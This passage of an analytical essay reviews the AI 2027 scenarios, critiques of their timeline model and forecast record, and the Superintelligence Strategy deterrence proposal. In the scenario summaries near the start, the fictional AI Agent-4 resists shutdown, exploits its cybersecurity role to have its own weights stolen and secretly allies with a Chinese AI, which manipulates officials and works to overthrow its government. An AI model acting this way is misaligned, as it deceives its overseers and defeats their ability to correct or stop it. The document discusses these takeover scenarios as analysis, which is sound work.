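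The treaty also depends on Consensus-1 having the goals its designers promised. Inspectors can count new chips but can't see the goals of the AI running on them. In the race ending, the hardware works as designed, and it enforces a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In the slowdown ending, China installs chips that help to bring down its government. Consensus-1 has to ignore later orders so that no government can tell it to stop enforcing the treaty, but this also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake in its goals.

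Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that nobody today could build an AI that reliably follows a treaty. They think it would be easy once people knew how to align a superintelligence, since an AI that can follow a company's Spec could follow a treaty instead. But the most dangerous part of the race comes before then. In December 2027 neither country has an AI it could trust to write the treaty, so the two governments would have to rely on inspections and monitoring devices.

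### When several AIs compete for control

By early 2026, two features of the slowdown ending looked doubtful, namely OpenBrain's clear lead over its American rivals and Agent-4's willingness to be shut down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* puts two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. The scenario keeps the 2027 dates so that readers can see the effect of these changes, but it also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Its author wrote it during a research training programme, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose the events.

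Close competition has mixed effects. The companies rush to sell their models, and a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software. Four patients die as a result. The deaths lead to more government oversight and make the public more willing to act when evidence against Agent-4 leaks. Having more companies also increases the chance that one of them succeeds at alignment. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do and ends up with an aligned model, Elara-3.

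Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. At DeepCent it forms a secret alliance with the Chinese AI, which becomes much more capable and takes the name Deep-2. The US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, and the President orders Agent-4 shut down. Deep-2 steers experts in China towards the view that Washington rejected Agent-4 because it wouldn't serve American dominance. By November China is ahead of the United States for the first time.

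Agent-4 then publishes its weights and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States wants to dominate the world. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that uses Agent-4. It also offers to share 15% of American AI compute with countries that let US inspectors check their datacenters, and opens its own datacenters to inspection in return. Close allies get votes on some major decisions. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, India, Pakistan and Brazil.

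The conflict spreads beyond the United States and China. On 4 December 2027, Iranian drones strike an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, whereas no state physically attacks a datacenter in either ending of *AI 2027*. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further.

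The United States has just regained a narrow lead and is tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades it to negotiate, arguing that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation the way people do. In the deal, Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, leaving 25% for Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had recently put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, which would have been worth about a tenth of space if all sides had cared only about their average winnings from a war. Elara-3 accepts much less than its strength would justify because a war would kill so many people and humanity might lose everything.

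The AIs again design Consensus-1, but it will take nearly a year to make enough chips for it. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use those chips for training. The economy suffers badly. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the servers let inspectors confirm that nobody is training AI, and the datacenters gradually reopen. AI 2027 credits people who worked on such devices before the crisis.

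Governments in this version accept far more intrusive checks and much higher costs than in the slowdown ending, but only after an attack and nuclear threats. China's leaders still don't know that their own AI has made a private bargain, and their government eventually falls. Kokotajlo thinks the move from crisis to treaty is a bit too fast and optimistic, though he has often seen similar things happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He says the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

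The scenario's author thinks the deal could also plausibly collapse, and says he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether he ended up so close to the original slowdown ending because the world works that way or because he couldn't imagine anything else.

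## Criticism of AI 2027 and how its forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* gave critics more to work with than earlier race stories because it published the models behind it, put figures on many of its events and paid people who found mistakes. Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was much larger than he had expected, and that many readers argued about the year, partly because of the title. That left less attention for what the two governments do in the story.

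### The timeline model

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed critique in June 2025. It covers only the model that forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, which the story places in March 2027. The model starts from an AI's time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by timing skilled people on software tasks and finding the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Lifland and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic used a stricter version that requires 80% success. They put that horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months.

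The forecasters had to guess how long an AI's time horizon must be before the AI counts as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic a month and a half. The forecasters also gave roughly equal weight, 40–45% each, to the horizon doubling at a constant pace and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

titotal objected most to the second curve. Doubling times of 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on never add up to more than 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029 wherever it starts. Someone who experimented with the code cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

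The curve also makes the disagreement between the two forecasters look smaller. Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's and about 16 to reach Lifland's. At a constant pace, that means 45 months or 73, before counting any help from AI. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it means 29 months or 37, a difference of eight months.

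titotal found plain errors too. The formula for AI's contribution to research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, when Jurkovic himself put the gain from AI at 3–30%. And a graph that the team had shared widely as its prediction had not come from the model at all.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, who had found other problems. Fixing the research formula moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After they also addressed Johnson's points and made a few small fixes of their own, the median under this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

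The AI 2027 forecasters kept their assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. They argue that an AI that beats the best people at tasks of every length has an unlimited time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Lifland has since raised his weight on shrinking doubling times to about 90%. He acknowledges that nobody knows how sharply they shrink, and he based his estimate partly on his own judgment of how much extra skill a 500-year task needs compared with a 100-year one.

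The critic titotal argues that people should not base life decisions on guesses like AI 2027's forecast. Six curves fitted to much the same data put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 team replies that anyone deciding whether to start law school is already betting on a date for AGI, so a flawed model is better than none. But the model's median moved by two years when readers checked its code, so it is too imprecise to separate 2027 from 2029. It can support the weaker claim that 2027 was possible, which outsiders accepted. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of AI takeover, noted that prediction markets also put the most likely date for AGI around the end of 2027, with a median of 2031.

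### A long chain of events

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that today's language models will lead to AGI, argued in May 2025 that the catastrophe in *AI 2027* is very unlikely because it depends on a long series of events, even if each one is plausible. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he also forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

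Lifland accepts that the details are unlikely. For example, the team had to choose a goal for its misaligned AI, and he thinks they gave the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But he points out that a writer who always picks the most likely next event ends up with a story that is too uneventful. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. Such an event is unlikely in any given month, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

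That is a good reason for the story to be so eventful, but it does not make any particular event more likely, including the theft of Agent-2 or the failed American retaliation.

The endings are even weaker. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone below 50%, and he says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. By these estimates, even if everything before the deaths in the race ending happens as written, the chance that they follow is only about 50%. The team also spent some time trying to write a good ending in which alignment takes much longer than a few months to solve, but dropped it because they could not find realistic political assumptions that would allow enough time.

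### Would everyone else's defences stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects AGI to arrive later than it does in the scenario, but he mostly sets the timeline aside in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the race ending, people have astonishing new medicine by 2029, yet a bioweapon kills nearly all of them in 2030. Buterin thinks a world with that medicine could also filter its air, disinfect it with ultraviolet light and test constantly for unknown germs. He also thinks AI could find and repair software flaws before attackers use them, and people could have their own AIs to warn them of manipulation.

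*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's essay and answers it in comments. Kokotajlo agrees that a slower timeline would leave more room for defensive technology. The best counter-argument is that, in the race ending, the most capable AIs in both countries are secretly allied and would design the filters and security software, so they could deliver poor versions or none. Buterin's hopes therefore depend on having several strong AIs that do not cooperate with each other against people.

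His argument also affects how much a lead matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that ordinary exponential growth preserves the ratio of power between rivals, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose the United States starts with 125 units of AI capability and China with 100. If both grow at the same rate, China has 800 when the United States reaches 1,000. If each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its own capability, China has only 333 by then, so a small lead has become a threefold one without special action by either side.

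Whether a threefold lead is dangerous depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs to overcome the follower's defences. If three to one is enough, the follower has reason to panic early, but if it takes thirty to one, the follower can wait and the leader gains less by racing. A government could therefore accept every figure in the scenario's intelligence explosion and still see no need to bomb a datacenter, provided it trusted its defences and its own AI. In the slowdown ending, China's government can't rely on its own AI, which is supposed to defend it but is working to overthrow it.

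### How fast would research speed up?

Other critics doubt that automating research would speed it up as much as AI 2027 assumes. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and forecasts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Redwood Research works on keeping AI under control and does not reject the idea of dangerous AI, but its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

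Evidence from the period on whether AI speeds up coding was mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later Anthropic survey of its technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if that estimate is right, research as a whole would speed up by less, because coding is only part of the work.

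In the scenario, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by about nine months. Lifland's median for that step is now two years, and he sees roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. He expects the gap to be shorter if coding is fully automated soon, because that would be a sign that progress needs less compute and research than people feared. Governments would then have the least time to react in the cases where the crisis comes earliest.

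### Armies that are slow to change

AI 2027 deals only briefly with how long a state takes to turn an invention into power, a question that international relations scholars have long studied. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by putting machine tools into many industries and training engineers to use them. Michael Horowitz makes a related argument about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), where he holds that money and a willingness to reorganise decide who benefits from a new weapon. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using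 them more effectively.

Both books are relevant to the timetable of *AI 2027*, though neither is about it. In the scenario, the Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026 but integrates the AI slowly because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. Months later, American officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave the side that is behind defenceless. On Ding's or Horowitz's account, the advances behind such a lead would barely have reached the armed forces in that time.

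AI 2027 answers this criticism in its plot for 2028, when superintelligent advisers win over the generals and run special economic zones where the usual rules do not apply. But that answer does not cover the war plans, which date from August 2027.

Hacking is the exception, since an attacker needs no factories and few trained troops. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists hacking among the first AI skills that will matter between states, and predicts that it will frighten people before AI-assisted bioterrorism does. Ding and Horowitz's criticism therefore applies less to the theft and cyberattacks that begin the conflict in AI 2027 than to the scenario's claims about military dominance. Officials might also act on a premature fear.

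### The 2025 forecasts

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, their estimate was closer to 75%.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
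| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Gap between the top American companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that compute would not dominate. They were grading their own forecasts, though they published the spreadsheet.

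The miss on SWE-bench looks smaller in hindsight. An OpenAI audit in February 2026, reported by The Decoder, examined 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that reject correct answers. Those problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the test, so even an excellent model might have had trouble reaching 85% without cheating.

Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the team had published, which contained an error. Readers who compared progress with that graph would have thought it was falling well behind when it was on schedule.

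The largest shortfall is in how much AI speeds up research, mainly because the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the starting point. The project explained that it lowered its estimate for early 2025 because of METR's trial, which came out after the scenario was written. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

### The revised dates

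If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect spending on chips and hiring of researchers to slow down, and accounting for this moved their range at the 65% pace to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

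Kokotajlo and Lifland had also pushed back their personal forecasts by early 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, though he still gave it about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland put an AI that fully automates coding at 2032 and AGI at 2035, and said he might soon move both slightly earlier. Both still put the single most likely year for AGI at around 2028 or 2029.

Lifland's median dates for the two milestones are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years. This is because both waiting times have a small chance of being extremely long, which makes the later median date even later. An official who subtracted one date from the other would think governments had more than twice as long to negotiate as Lifland expects.

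Newer data have not settled the argument with titotal. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and a correction in March lowered some recent results. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, hardly different from the original model's starting pace. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, doublings would have taken a little over three months by then.

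### The 2026 figures and the story about China

In AI 2027, the leading company, OpenBrain, has revenue of $35 billion in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the start of the year and over $40 billion by mid-August, according to The Business Times. If it rose steadily to the August level and then stayed there, OpenAI would take in about $34 billion over the year. If Axios' unconfirmed September figure of nearly $70 billion is right and growth then stops, the total would be about $43 billion. Anthropic's reported annualised revenue of $65 billion was above the $55 billion projected for OpenBrain at the end of the year.

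Valuations are behind the scenario, in which the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investment is close to the forecast in *AI 2027*, which puts the cost of all the AI compute in use worldwide at $1 trillion in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. Those sums include ordinary cloud computing and buildings that are not yet running, but they leave out other companies and earlier years.

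AI 2027's forecast for coding ability is becoming hard to check. If progress matches the scenario's pace, by the end of 2026 an AI should be able to complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80% success. METR said in May that its tests give unreliable results above 16 hours.

AI 2027's accurate forecasts are mostly of quantities projected by extending existing trends. They show that the amount of money and chips in AI kept growing quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of what governments would do, as are the accurate forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

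Suppose that in 2025 fast and slow AI progress were equally likely, and that the chance of a US–China crisis was 20% if progress was fast and 2% if it was slow. The overall risk would be 11%. If strong revenue growth is three times as likely when progress is fast, seeing it raises the chance of fast progress to 75% and the risk of a crisis to about 15.5%. The 20% stays the same because revenue growth is not evidence of how the two governments would behave. Anyone who thought in 2025 that the scenario made its leaders too reckless has no reason to change their mind because of OpenAI's sales.

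Most of the political events in AI 2027 are not yet due, since the theft comes in February 2027 and the war plans in August 2027. One exception is Beijing's order that its AI companies share their research from mid-2026. But in September, Xiaomi was still advertising a model that outscored its Chinese rivals, SiliconANGLE reported.

AI 2027's wrong forecast of the gap between American companies matters more for the politics than its accurate forecasts of revenue. In the scenario, the vote on Agent-4 decides what the United States does only because OpenBrain is months ahead of its American rivals. With rivals actually zero to two months behind, a pause at one company would give the lead to another American company before it helped China. To slow American AI development, the US government would have to stop several companies at once.

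## Superintelligence Strategy (2025): deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published a month before *AI 2027* came out, proposes that governments prepare cyberattacks on rival AI projects in advance and let their rivals know it, so that the threat deters a bid for superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent only after the theft of Agent-2, and they do little damage.

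*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't base its argument on AGI, a term it describes as too vague to guide policy. In 2024 an AI could solve hard physics problems and still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", so the paper argues that there is no clear moment when someone will have achieved AGI. It focuses instead on three abilities: expert hacking, expert virology, and AI research that runs without human researchers. It calls fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion", because each generation of AI would design the next, and argues that superintelligence would probably come from one.

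### Why a rival would act

If the United States starts an intelligence recursion and loses control of the AI, every country is in danger, including China. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave China at its mercy. China's survival is at risk either way, and the United States would face the same risk if China started one first.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack or beat its forces with better drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too. Its AI might find submarines in the open ocean and mobile missile launchers on land, or design a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security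 in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that anyone who expects superintelligence not to change the balance of power is betting that few such inventions remain.

The rival has more to fear than the builder. Suppose, for illustration, that an American project has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI and, if it keeps control, a 50% chance of gaining a strategic monopoly. The United States then runs a 20% risk of disaster, and China runs a 60% risk (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). If American researchers solved the control problem completely, the American risk would fall to zero, but China's would fall only to 50%. Progress on safety would therefore do little to calm Beijing, although it might make Washington more willing to go ahead.

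Promises would not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

The argument is weak where it infers that a state with a reason to attack would do so. Superintelligence Strategy cites Burr and Richelson's history of the years 1960–64, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. They decided against it, even though the United States had a clear motive and was far stronger than China, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A Chinese government facing an American superintelligence project would have a stronger motive than the United States had then, if it believed the claims about superintelligence, but it would also be attacking a much more dangerous opponent than China was.

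### The ladder, from spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming" for any attack on a rival's AI project. They give an example in which escalation starts with espionage and then crosses thresholds into covert sabotage, overt sabotage, physical force and broader hostilities.

Espionage is meant to show what the rival is building, how far it has got and what an attack would need to hit. It adds little danger, since the two governments spy on each other anyway, and good intelligence can prevent an attack on a harmless project. Hendrycks told Frazier that the United States is "basically an open book" on AI, and he doesn't want its companies to try to keep a superpower out. He said that would take many years, lose them many of their best researchers and probably make the standoff less stable. Aschenbrenner does want them to try, because he thinks secrecy protects the lead.

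Covert sabotage is meant to delay a project without open confrontation. An attacker might interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable anyway, so the developer may blame bad luck and try again. Undetected sabotage can therefore slow a project without deterring the next one. If the developer does find the interference, it may start to suspect foreign sabotage in every ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues also place the theft of model weights at this level, although theft speeds up the thief rather than slowing the victim. In *AI 2027*, such a theft starts the exchange of attacks.

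Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, as a precedent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments are willing to sabotage rivals' nuclear programmes, but Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea has the bomb. None of the three targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's, so the cases are weak evidence of how a superpower would respond.

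An overt cyberattack does damage that the victim can see, for example by deleting code or disabling a datacenter's cooling. It interrupts the work and shows how seriously the attacker takes the project. The victim's government then has to respond in front of its own public, and may retaliate against the attacker's datacenters or other targets. If the attack hits a power plant that also supplies a city, it may look like an attack on the population.

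A physical strike on a datacenter or its power plant would destroy equipment that the victim could not quickly replace. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the podcast. But their argument that no state can protect a bid for dominance relies heavily on the possibility of a strike. They say that above-ground datacenters can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool and very hard to expand tenfold, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

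A missile strike could also be the first step that kills people. The country under attack might not know until impact whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead, and it would have to decide how to answer an attack on its own soil. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI-driven monitoring made projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, a rival would have only missiles left to threaten them with. Better computer security would then make the standoff more dangerous.

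At the top of the ladder, a state attacks many datacenters at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI. The aim is to deter a project even when its datacenter is out of reach, and a state can make the threat long before the datacenter opens. At this stage, the dispute is an ordinary confrontation between nuclear powers, with all the dangers such confrontations had before AI.

### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

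Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to follow a path similar to the one that led to mutual assured destruction (MAD). After the American nuclear monopoly ended, both superpowers gradually accepted that trying to dominate the other could lead to their own destruction. With AI, each superpower would build powerful systems, see that the other can sabotage them, and give up trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual disarmament unstable in both cases. MAIM would exist alongside MAD as a second shared vulnerability.

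Hendrycks and colleagues draw their main lesson from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences because a country that could stop incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first. They ask each government to keep its most valuable AI projects open to attack, under a similar understanding that nobody will bury or fortify the largest datacenters. Even rumours of such work, they argue, could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

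Hendrycks told Frazier that he uses the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD, and the two work differently. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat therefore doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked, because the prospect of losing the project can deter by itself. They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though the usual term would be prevention, since the rival is not about to attack anyone. The original paper distinguished the approach less clearly from retaliation, and its conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response".

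A failure of MAIM would also do less harm than a single failure of nuclear deterrence, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. MAIM could fail several times, with a training run ruined each time, and still hold back superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will do so for some years, until states can move to a system based on verification.

### Keeping the standoff stable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that this kind of standoff may be the default. It says the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help meet one of these conditions or limit the harm if an attack occurs.

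*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that both governments know the escalation ladder and know that the other is ready to use it. If China disabled the cooling at an American datacenter during a tense month around Taiwan, American officials might interpret this as the start of an invasion. If the two sides had already discussed how each would respond to a dangerous training run, the officials would at least have another explanation to consider. Neither government can be completely open, though, because if it revealed a software flaw it planned to use, the other would soon fix it.

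A shared escalation ladder also needs some idea of what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the main red line, but otherwise defend a degree of vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

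Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that no state has to choose between doing nothing and firing a missile. They suggest measuring progress by the number of serious unpatched flaws that could disable a major AI project, though criminals could exploit the same flaws.

Superintelligence Strategy recommends building large datacenters far from cities, as missile silos were, so that an attack on one would not also harm people nearby. Hendrycks extended this reasoning to electricity when he spoke to Frazier, saying that a datacenter with its own power supply can lose that supply without blacking out a city.

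The proposals on transparency are meant to protect ordinary AI services. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, which would let it distinguish a project that might produce superintelligence from a datacenter that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Aerial photographs would be less useful for AI, because a company can train a new model and serve customers from the same building, so an inspector would have to check what the chips are doing.

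*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using an AI as the inspector. A human inspector who read a company's code would learn its secrets, but an AI could read the code on site and report only whether the company was keeping to its declared limits. The paper calls this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would need to trust the AI, so they would probably have to build it together or each check its design. In *AI 2027*, the talks over DeepCent-2 fail because of a similar problem, as China won't trust an American test.

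In the end, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the tools by whether a state can use them alone:

| | One state alone | States together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a rival is doing | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping it | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

They hope states will move from the left column to the right, because a government that wants the benefits of more capable AI has a reason to accept inspection if the alternative is sabotage. They do not want the standoff to last decades. In their best case, trade and rising wealth improve relations, and the great powers then allow a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision, with agreed shares of the benefits. They still expect superintelligence to be built, but later and by agreement.

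### Why they reject the alternatives

Hendrycks and colleagues weigh three other strategies. One would impose no restrictions on AI companies, sell chips to any buyer and go on publishing the weights of advanced American models. Its supporters say that rules would slow American companies and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this strategy neither credible nor coherent. Part of the incoherence is that someone who fears China will win has little reason to sell it the best chips. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more that terrorists could strip the safeguards from a published model, which nobody can recall, and use it to make a biological weapon.

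Another strategy is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers stop AI development immediately or when tests reveal a dangerous ability such as autonomous hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly those abilities. Each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret and, without verification, would have no way to find out. They conclude that a treaty without the threat of force behind it would fail.

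This objection is weaker than it looks, because Hendrycks and Khoja's own plan relies on inspections. If inspectors can tell whether a datacenter is training a dangerous model, a moratorium would not have to rest on trust. The remaining disagreement is about enforcement and whether the threat or the agreement should come first. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments won't set up verification unless they already feel threatened, so they start with the threat.

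Among the alternatives, Hendrycks and colleagues most strongly criticise a monopoly, in particular an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in November 2024. They map its possible outcomes. If China doesn't sabotage the project, either country may pull ahead, and the leader may or may not control its AI. The United States crushes China in one ending, and China crushes the United States in another. In the rest, everybody dies or the two countries end up in a worse confrontation than before. They call extreme escalation the typical result but give no probabilities.

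They also doubt that such a project could stay secret or safe. Satellites would detect a vast compound in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. Many of those researchers would be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks told Frazier that the narrowing gap between the two countries had further weakened the case for the project, because the plan assumes a substantial lead.

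Private AI projects might also provoke a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of the world's most powerful companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. By this reasoning, China could have grounds to sabotage a private American company even if Washington had no plan for dominance. The US government would then have to respond to an attack on a project it did not run and could not easily stop.

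### Chips, terrorists and Taiwan

The paper's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is about terrorists and small pariah states, which threats of sabotage may not restrain. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium, to protect model weights from theft, and to make AI companies screen their users and block dangerous requests. Competitiveness covers military drones, AI in command systems, easier immigration for AI scientists, legal duties for AI agents and help for societies disrupted by automation. In this part, Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make advanced chips at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off its supply. This fits awkwardly with deterrence, since Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain among the weaknesses that let powerful states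 hold back a rival's AI, and American factories would remove much of that weakness for the United States alone.

### Description, prediction or proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. In the abstract, they write that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Elsewhere they write that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, that it "could emerge", and that it "may soon exist". In the podcast, Hendrycks said more plainly that he was describing where the world might be later and that he didn't think the idea had been on China's radar.

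Superintelligence Strategy describes datacenters as large, visible and easy to damage, claims that were reasonable in 2025 and that anyone can check. But deterrence also requires governments to know about this weakness and expect others to exploit it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states must "collectively recognize" their situation. If Chinese leaders had not thought about it by March 2025, then by the paper's own test sabotage was possible but deterrence did not yet exist.

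The claim that states will act is a prediction, which Hendrycks expected to come true as more officials accepted what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the belief that AI will be enormously powerful within the decade. The Center for AI Safety introduced the paper in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, where a reader, crediting the writer Robert Wright, commented that a rational adversary would already be sabotaging American projects and asked why none seemed to be doing so. Perhaps foreign governments did not yet believe in superintelligence, or thought that they could steal what they needed. Successful covert sabotage would also go unseen, which makes the prediction hard to refute at the lower end of the escalation ladder.

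By autumn 2026 there were some signs that Beijing saw American AI as a danger. According to *We're all going to die?*, China's state security minister wrote that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. His complaint was about hacking, which falls well short of a warning that China would stop an American bid for superintelligence. In Washington, a presidential order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), the order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme is not meant to build superintelligence, but that might not reassure an analyst in Beijing.

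The stabilising measures are a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare themselves to Cold War writers who analysed MAD without wanting a nuclear war. But they do advise states to acquire the means for such attacks and to make the threat believable. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm presented the whole strategy as recommendations that policymakers "must put" into action. A Chinese official who read it would learn that prominent Americans considered sabotage a normal response to a bid for dominance, and might plan for sabotage by either side.

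## Would the threat of sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

A threat of sabotage might lead a government to give up a bid for superintelligence. It might also lead the government to hide its project or attack first. Three RAND researchers raised the second possibility eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, and other critics followed. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025.

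### What spies can and cannot see

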